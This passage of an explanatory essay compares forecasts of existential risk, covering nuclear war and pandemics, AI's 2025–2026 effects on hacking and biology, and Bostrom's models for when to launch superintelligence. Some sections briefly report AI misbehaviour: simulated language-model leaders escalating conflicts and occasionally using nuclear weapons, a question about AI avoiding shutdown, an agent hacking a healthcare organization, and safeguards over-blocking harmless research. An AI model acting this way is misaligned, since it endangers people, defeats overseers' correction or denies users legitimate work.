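According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the superforecasters also gave pandemics a 1.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.012% chance of causing extinction. They gave natural disasters such as asteroids a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.004% chance of causing extinction.

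In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that hardly any participants changed their minds. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will show they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that worries a good deal about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also noticed that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those who took the subject most seriously.

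### Why nobody should subtract the medians

Subtracting the AI row from the total, as Beckstead did with the 2008 survey, does not give a reliable estimate of background risk. For the experts, it leaves 8% for every catastrophe not caused by AI, but the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons alone 8%, which would leave nothing for pandemics. The total comes from the experts as a whole, the AI figure from 30 AI experts, and the nuclear figure from 13 nuclear experts. The superforecasters' answers don't add up either. Subtraction leaves 0.62% for extinction from causes other than AI, about seven times the sum of the causes they estimated one by one.

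Subtracting medians can fail even when the same people answer every question. Suppose three forecasters put the risk from AI at 0%, 1% and 10%, and the risk from all other causes at 10%, 1% and 0%, respectively. Their totals are 10%, 2% and 10%. Subtracting the median for AI (1%) from the median total (10%) gives 9% for other causes, but the median forecast for other causes is 1%.

To get a usable remainder, an analyst has to do the subtraction for each forecaster before taking the median, or ask forecasters for the remainder directly. Even then, a forecast of nuclear war by 2100 covers a century in which somebody will probably build very powerful AI. A government deciding whether to launch a superintelligence needs an estimate of the risk if nobody launches one, and the tournament didn't include that question.

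### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants still did no better than simple rules that always predict no change or extend the current trend. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's, and it may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules scored well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, which makes the rules poor guides to catastrophe. A forecaster who predicted "no pandemic" every year from 2010 would have been right until Covid-19.

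Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts predicted that machines would be removing 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 320,000. The actual figure was about 10,000.

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts assigned 24.6%.

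An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had produced similar results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the experiment's second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

The institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimate of any long-term risk, so the scores don't show that the superforecasters are also wrong about the danger from AI. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how dangerous it is. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to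 6%. Most of the disagreement therefore remained even when both groups assumed rapid progress.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks to look for questions that might settle their disagreement sooner. The worried group's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover dangerous abilities, such as avoiding shutdown, in an AI system by 2030. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

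### Too slow about AI

More recent forecasts have had the same fault. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September.

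The worst miss came from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

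One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median answers in a survey with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The forecasts were about right on a test of AI research skills, fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, and far too low only on a test of hacking. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore about right for longer forecasts but too strong for forecasts one year ahead.

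Shorter AI timelines leave less time for other dangers to build up. At a hazard of 0.25% a year, the risk of some other catastrophe happening first is about 6% if superintelligence is 25 years away, but under 1% if it is three years away. In the three-year case, hurrying could therefore avoid less than one percentage point of risk. People who have shortened their AI forecasts should give less weight to the argument that building it faster protects the world from other dangers.

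### Two per cent a year, or six in a trillion

Estimates of nuclear risk differ far more than forecasts of AI benchmarks. One of the highest comes from David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), Gross said serious experts in the twentieth century had put the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year. He would "conservatively estimate" 2% now, because arms control treaties have collapsed, more countries want nuclear weapons and Russia is at war in Ukraine. Those are good reasons to think the risk has risen, but he didn't explain how they led him to 2%, and he has said the figure is not rigorous.

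Gross told the interviewer, who has two young sons, that their "mean lifetime" might therefore be about 35 years. At a risk of 2% a year, 35 years is the half-life, and the mean is 50 years. By July, he and two other laureates were using the correct term, warning in the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) that the half-life of civilization is 34 years. Both estimates assume that a nuclear war would kill everyone or end civilization, but a small one might do neither.

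*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists so far. The researchers asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, while a sample of the American public gave 10%.

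The researcher Vasco Grilo is at the other extreme and has criticized Ord's estimates as far too high. He puts the annual chance of human extinction through nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. He thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is lower still, because another intelligent species would probably evolve before the Earth became uninhabitable.

Here are the main estimates as constant yearly rates:

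| Whose estimate | Event | Yearly rate | One year in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | 2% | 50 |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Any use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.7% | 150 |
| American public, 2024 | 10 million deaths | 0.5% | 200 |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 400 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 0.11% | 900 |
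| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| Grilo | Extinction | 0.0000000006% | 170 billion |

Gross's figure is more than three billion times Grilo's, but the two figures are estimates of different events. The yearly chance of extinction by nuclear war is the yearly chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war kills everyone. Gross and Ord could both be right if about one nuclear war in 2,000 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The superforecasters of 2022 seem to have thought that roughly one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would lead to extinction, and the nuclear experts one in fifteen.

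Much of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about nuclear winter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted whether a global war would. Many pointed out how hard it is to kill people in the Arctic or on remote Pacific islands. That is a good reason to consider extinction far less likely than war. But Grilo's estimate is more than a million times lower than the superforecasters' for nearly the same event, so definitions can't explain the whole gap.

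Some of it may come from how badly people handle tiny probabilities. When the institute asked the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expects a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers. Still, the difference between estimates of 0.001% and 0.0001% doesn't mean much.

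The superforecasters in the table gave almost the same yearly rate for a war that kills 10 million people as for one that kills 800 million, though the smaller toll is surely more likely. The two groups answered two years apart and had different deadlines, but the match still suggests that even very careful forecasters can't tell a rate of 0.05% from one twice as high.

### Eighty-five seconds to midnight

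The Doomsday Clock, the most famous measure of danger, is not in the table because it isn't a probability. A board of specialists sets it each year to show how close they think humanity is to destroying itself. On January 27, 2026, they moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives their reasons, including fighting that involved nuclear powers in three regions, the coming end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, climate change, engineered organisms, AI and the rise of autocrats.

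The Clock shows whether these specialists think the world is getting safer or more dangerous, and is meant to get leaders to act. A second on it doesn't stand for any amount of risk or time, so nobody can convert 85 seconds into a hazard rate or check afterward how accurate the setting was. Even comparing different years is hard, because the hands stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis and the board now considers many dangers it ignored in 1962. The setting may be good evidence that informed people are alarmed, but a government can't use it to estimate how much risk a five-year delay would add.

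### What anyone can check

Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score, as the nuclear survey shows. Superforecasters gave a 99% chance of reaching 2045 without a nuclear catastrophe, and experts gave 95%. If none occurs by then, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 1.04 to 1. It would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to favor them by 20 to 1.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, but the participants couldn't agree on which events were similar. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Others counted zero, because those bombs did not kill a tenth of humanity or because a world war was under way. One team found that this choice alone could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 sets an upper limit on the risk,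 but that limit is higher than every figure in the table.

Base rates work much better for natural disasters, because asteroids and volcanoes have left a geological record. For these risks, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction is within about a factor of two of Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, once both are adjusted to cover the same number of years. For engineered diseases, which have almost no record, Ord's estimate is hundreds of times higher than theirs. The agreement on natural disasters comes from shared evidence rather than similar temperaments, though it doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

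Near-term questions can identify bad forecasters, though the tournament's scores so far provide little evidence of whose forecasts for 2100 are right. A longer test by Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts*, is a bit more encouraging. It scored predictions that experts and nonexperts had made in 1988 and 1997 about borders and nuclear weapons, some of them reaching 25 years ahead. The experts were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. So knowledge of a subject can improve forecasts over decades, but it often doesn't, as when Lugar's experts expected six new nuclear powers in twenty years.

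Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they guess one another's answers, so it relies on agreement between them. In the tournament, people who were better at this gave lower estimates of every risk. Those estimates deserve more weight if the skill goes with accuracy, and some evidence suggests that it does over short periods. But the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small group who often talk, so their scores may reflect familiarity more than judgment. Forecasters can also agree and be wrong, as most of them were about AI and mathematics.

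The most useful way to check a risk estimate is to break the risk into steps and watch whether the early ones happen. The nuclear weapons experts gave a median 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and the experts who answered thought an invasion would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe about 2.3 times. Together, these answers put more than half of the 5% risk in futures where China invades Taiwan by 2030. If 2030 comes without an invasion, those experts should lower their estimate to about 3%. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from different questions. According to the Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, Swift Centre forecasters have used the same approach during fighting between India and Pakistan and produced forecasts within 12 hours.

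Breaking a risk into steps also exposes mistakes. A third of the participants in the nuclear survey gave at least one answer that contradicted their other answers or their explanation. But the resulting estimate can still be wrong if it omits a route to disaster, or if it treats safeguards as independent when they may fail together, as Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory did.

AI may make these checks much less work. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how much of that skill carries over to unusual questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. In an afternoon, an AI system could estimate the probability of every step on the way to a nuclear war, but its estimate for 2100 would be as hard to score as a human forecaster's.

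### Deciding with a range this wide

Decision-makers should first work out which figures would change their decision. Suppose a government could delay a superintelligence by ten years, and the extra research would make the launch one percentage point safer. If the government cares most about humanity's survival, the delay is worthwhile as long as other existential dangers add less than about 0.1% risk a year. Every estimate of extinction by nuclear war in the table is at least fourteen times lower than that. The government doesn't need to know whether Ord or Grilo is right, because both put the risk from nuclear war too low to affect this choice.

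The decision whether to delay does depend on the other dangers. Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to about 0.09% a year, close to the break-even point. The superforecasters' estimates for the separate causes add up to only about 0.001% a year, which strongly favors delay. They disagree mostly about engineered diseases and technologies that don't exist yet, so better estimates of those risks would be far more useful than another estimate of nuclear war.

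The answer can change if the government counts only people alive today, because a war that spares humanity could still kill most of them. If a large nuclear war would kill half of the world's people, each person's chance of dying that way during the ten years is about 9% using Gross's annual estimate of 2%, and about 0.5% using the nuclear experts' 0.11%. The delay would be a terrible mistake if Gross is right, but still worthwhile if the experts are.

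A decision-maker who can't choose between two such figures should average them, weighting each by how believable it is. Suppose an official at first thinks the yearly chance of a major nuclear war is equally likely to be 2% or 0.05%. The simple average is about 1%. But at 2% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war from 1949 to 2026 was only about one in five, compared with 96% at 0.05% a year. Because no such war happened, the weight on the 2% figure falls to 18% and the average to 0.4%. The average still depends almost entirely on the higher figure, so the official should closely examine where that figure came from.

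A range this wide also makes it easy to cherry-pick, since people can accurately quote Gross if they want to hurry or Grilo if they want to wait. Officials can guard against this by asking for the estimate before anyone says which project it will support, and by asking what the decision would be at each end of the range.

Sometimes high and low estimates support the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues asked what a nonprofit could achieve by spending $500 million to promote a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed countries. The experts thought the money would raise the chance of the network being built from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a quarter. If the risk of a catastrophe causing at least 10 million deaths is 5%, the spending would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters were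 more doubtful at every step, and their figures give 1,200 lives, at about $420,000 each. American government agencies routinely accept costs of more than $10 million to save one life, so the network looks like a bargain on either group's estimates.

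## 2025–2026: Whether AI lowers or raises the other dangers

A secure communications network would reduce one danger, but advocates of early superintelligence expect it to reduce nearly all of them. Beckstead, Binder and McAleese built that expectation into their models. Nobody can test it yet because no superintelligence exists, but weaker AI systems already affect several of these dangers. Although their effects are an imperfect guide to what a far more capable system would do, they matter because the world has to get through the years before any superintelligence is launched.

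### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack is unlikely to end civilization, but one on power grids or military networks could do great damage or help start a war. AI's effects are easiest to see in cybersecurity, because both attackers and defenders already use it heavily.

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave about fifty organizations access to a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix them before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the organizations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

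A flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. By May, the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release. A few months later, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) went through Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic said it had 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but he took these figures from Anthropic's records.

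Companies can patch their own code faster, though not always safely. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. That month Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator all had outages, which suggested that rushed patches were breaking systems.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record patching but no comparable rise in attacks. On November 3 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents was a real prospect (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).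 Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The June warning was about right, at least on direction and timing.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. AI mainly made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warned that this might not last. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), an analyst describes a hacker who gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions for attacking an Argentine healthcare organization. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

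Known precautions work, which is reassuring, but many organizations have neglected them for decades. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Anthropic likewise expects software to end up much safer after a risky period. They may be right, but the harm would come first, and the size of the later benefit is still a forecast.

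### Pandemics

AI could help scientists develop vaccines and drugs, but it could also help somebody make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test of that risk. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that modeled the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

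Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, but with only nine people finishing, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little and very probably did not turn beginners into experts. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

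Models have improved a good deal since then. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These are a developer's judgments about what could happen, and they don't contradict the trial, which measured what beginners achieved with models a year older.

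Anthropic responded with safeguards that block risky biology questions, but these can also obstruct useful research. The company had already loosened an earlier version in August because it blocked too many harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% but still barred work in virology and toxicology. Vaccine research also depends on virology. By November, biomedical researchers could apply for a version with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

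Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its models are speeding up the development of new treatments. That is a company's description of its own product, and patients benefit only if the treatments work. In 2025, researchers reported measured results from a trial of a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine had discovered with AI. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients, and the drug has nothing to do with pandemics.

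A closer case is EVEscape, a model that scientists at Harvard and Oxford described in 2023. They trained it on data from before Covid-19 and used it to predict which mutations would help the virus evade immunity. About half of its top predictions for a key part of the virus had appeared by 2023. This is impressive, but no lives depended on the predictions because the scientists ran the test after the fact.

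Faster design would also help less than it seems to because, as with software flaws, much of the delay comes after the discovery. Scientists designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, then spent eleven months testing and manufacturing it before regulators allowed its use.

### Nuclear war

AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war by giving governments better information, though there is no evidence so far that it has. It can sort satellite images quickly, which could help inspectors verify a treaty, and a good warning system might have prevented the false alarm Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983.

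Better information could also make a war more likely. Submarines carry many of the weapons that each side counts on to survive an attack. If AI made submarines easy to find, a government would have more to gain by striking first and more reason to fear that its rival would. A country could also start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence first.

There is little direct evidence. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, and governments are not proposing to let language models control their missiles.

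AI has already affected conventional war. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, an AI-enabled system called Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The strike suggests that officers who can choose targets this quickly may not check them carefully enough. It is weak evidence about the odds of nuclear war, but a similar failure in a nuclear crisis would be far worse.

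Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. But he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor peace in the way he thought it would favor health.

### Climate change

Most claims about AI and the climate are still projections. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could avoid emissions equal to about 5% of the world's energy-related total in 2035, but it warned that such adoption was not guaranteed. Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the agency expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. It projected that data centers would produce less than 1.5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, so AI would reduce emissions on balance if even a third of the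 projected saving happened.

AI has already helped reduce one cause of warming on a small scale. In 2023, Google and American Airlines used AI forecasts to steer 70 test flights away from air where planes leave contrails, the trails of ice cloud that trap heat. The flights produced 54% less contrail but burned about 2% more fuel. Companies could use a tool like this without further progress in AI.

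### Counting AI's own risks

Part of the danger from the hacking of 2026 comes from AI progress itself. Anyone who cites the hacking as evidence that the world is getting more dangerous, and so needs superintelligence sooner, should count that part as a risk of speeding up AI rather than as background risk.

Counting a risk that comes from AI as a background risk throws the comparison off by twice the size of that risk. Ord's estimates for the century are 10% for AI and about 9% for everything else. Suppose 2 points of the 9% come from people using AI to make weapons. A comparison between building AI and never building it should then use 12% and 7% instead of 10% and 9%. Moving the 2 points from one side to the other widens the gap from one point to five. Nobody can make this correction precisely, since Ord didn't say how much of his estimate for engineered pandemics involves AI.

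The same mistake affects yearly rates. Suppose that the hazard from war, disease and similar dangers is 0.1% a year, and that AI progress raises it to 0.3% for ten years before it brings any benefit. The chance of surviving those years falls from 99.0% to 97.0%. Even if a superintelligence then arrives safely and ends every other danger, it takes another twenty years to make up that loss.

| Yearly hazard in the ten years before launch | Chance of catastrophe in those years | Years after a harmless launch to break even | Years after a launch with a 5% risk |
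|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0 | 51 |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 10 | 61 |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 20 | 71 |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 40 | 91 |

The last two columns compare each path with a world that stays at 0.1% a year and never launches.

These hazards are made up, and most of the harm that AI did in 2026 fell far short of an existential catastrophe. AI could also lower the hazard before a launch. If better patching and faster vaccines halved it to 0.05% a year, the chance of surviving the ten years would rise to 99.5%. But a hazard of 0.1% can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points and can rise by much more, so the possible gain before launch is smaller than the possible loss.

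Some of the danger from AI, however, already exists and can't be undone. Hackers in 2026 often used cheap AI models that anyone can download, and no government can recall every copy. For a government deciding today whether to launch a superintelligence, the danger from those copies is background risk, even though AI caused it. Under Binder's rule, that danger is a reason to launch sooner. If the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, raising the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.3% shortens the best wait from 23 years to 12.

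This gives AI companies a bad incentive, because the more dangerous their current products make the world, the stronger the argument for their next one. Governments should therefore ask how much of the added danger they could remove directly, for instance by restricting models before release. Only the danger that would remain after such measures should count as a risk of delaying the next product.

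### Vaccines, treaties and patches

People could also build better defenses during the wait, and some narrower tools have worked well. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year. Arms control helped reduce the world's nuclear weapons from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s.

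Other steps would require little effort and no superintelligence. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* describes a proposal by Nobel laureates that at least two people should have to agree before a country launches a nuclear attack. The United States doesn't require this. In 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed, though only in a statement, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

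Narrow AI can help with many of these tools. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI tools without the full combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence could deliver most of what people want from superintelligence. If narrower measures cut the background hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.04%, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of 0.4% instead of 1%. The best delay under Binder's rule would grow from 23 years to 32.

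Advocates of superintelligence reply that narrow tools protect only against known dangers, while Ord puts the risk from unforeseen dangers at 3.3%. A general problem-solver does have an advantage here, although some general precautions, such as food reserves and secure communications, help against surprises too. Amodei also argues that AI would transform biology only if it could do nearly everything biologists do, including designing and directing experiments. He may be right about the speed of progress, but a system that can do all of biology isn't necessarily a superintelligence, and it would need stronger safeguards than a tool that predicts mutations.

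Governments have had vaccines, treaties and clean energy for decades and have used them badly, which is the most serious objection to relying on these tools. But a superintelligence would face the same governments. It could design a perfect disarmament treaty, and the nuclear powers could still refuse to sign it. For it to succeed anyway, its makers would have to give it the power to overrule governments, which would make a mistake at launch much more dangerous.

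## 2026: Bostrom's case for early superintelligence and the replies

Bostrom's 2026 case for building superintelligence early relies mainly on the hope that it would cure diseases, which it might do even if it couldn't persuade a single government to disarm. He counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he argues that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, within a few decades. He sets aside what he calls arcane questions, such as whether we live in a computer simulation.

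### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to about 1,400 years of life. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. At a 90% risk of annihilation, the average person could still expect 140 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

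Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. He told readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that the figure only shows what happens to life expectancy under his assumptions.

The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. In much of the paper, Bostrom discounts the future at 3%, so each year counts 3% less than the one before. Most of the 1,400 years then count for very little. All 1,400 together are worth less than twice as much as the 40 years, and the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44%.

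### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model works much like Binder's, with ordinary death in place of catastrophe. People die at a constant 2.5% a year (one in 40) until the launch and at about 0.07% a year after a successful one. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is how fast the launch risk is falling. If it falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. The launch should then wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

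Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. These are some of the best waits from Bostrom's tables:

| What the calculation includes | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 1% a year | Starts at 80%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 14 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11 years | 29 years | 76 years |
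| Also life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | none | 27 years |
| Also less value for each extra year | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

Discounting lengthens the waits because it reduces the value of the long life that could follow the launch. Assuming a better quality of life after the launch shortens them, because each year of delay is then a year lived at the lower quality. The last row reflects that most people would value ten more years more if they had 30 left than if they had 1,390. As Bostrom says, few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once.

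Even with that caution, the launch risks after the waits in the last row are 18%, 21%, 48% and 58%. The waits also depend heavily on the assumptions. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how people value the future. A government would have to decide how to value the future before it could use the table.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

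Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study that system and use its abilities to help. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

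On this schedule, a 50% risk falls to about 35% in the first few months and to 26% after 1.3 years, when the fast progress ends. If such a system existed today and the risk fell by 5% a year after that, the best pause would be 1.3 years, whether the risk started at 20% or 50%.

The same schedule gives a reason to hurry at first. Suppose a launch-ready system is ten years away and research before then reduces the risk by only 5% a year. Bostrom calculates that if developers could build the system at once, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. He uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach of building quickly and then pausing before launch.

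This advice depends on a burst of progress that nobody has measured. Researchers could plausibly learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors, but the advice also requires the finished system to be harmless until somebody decides to launch it. One LessWrong reader called the plan the "Tokyo Drift strategy", after a film about street racing, because it is like accelerating toward a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks his conclusions should also apply to a gradual one.

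Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date of superintelligence and attempts to change it could have side effects that matter more than the timing.

### Ordinary death as the background risk

Bostrom's argument for haste relies on the undisputed fact that people grow old and die, whereas earlier ones relied on forecasts of war, famine or plague. Critics therefore can't rebut it by pointing to a long record of false alarms.

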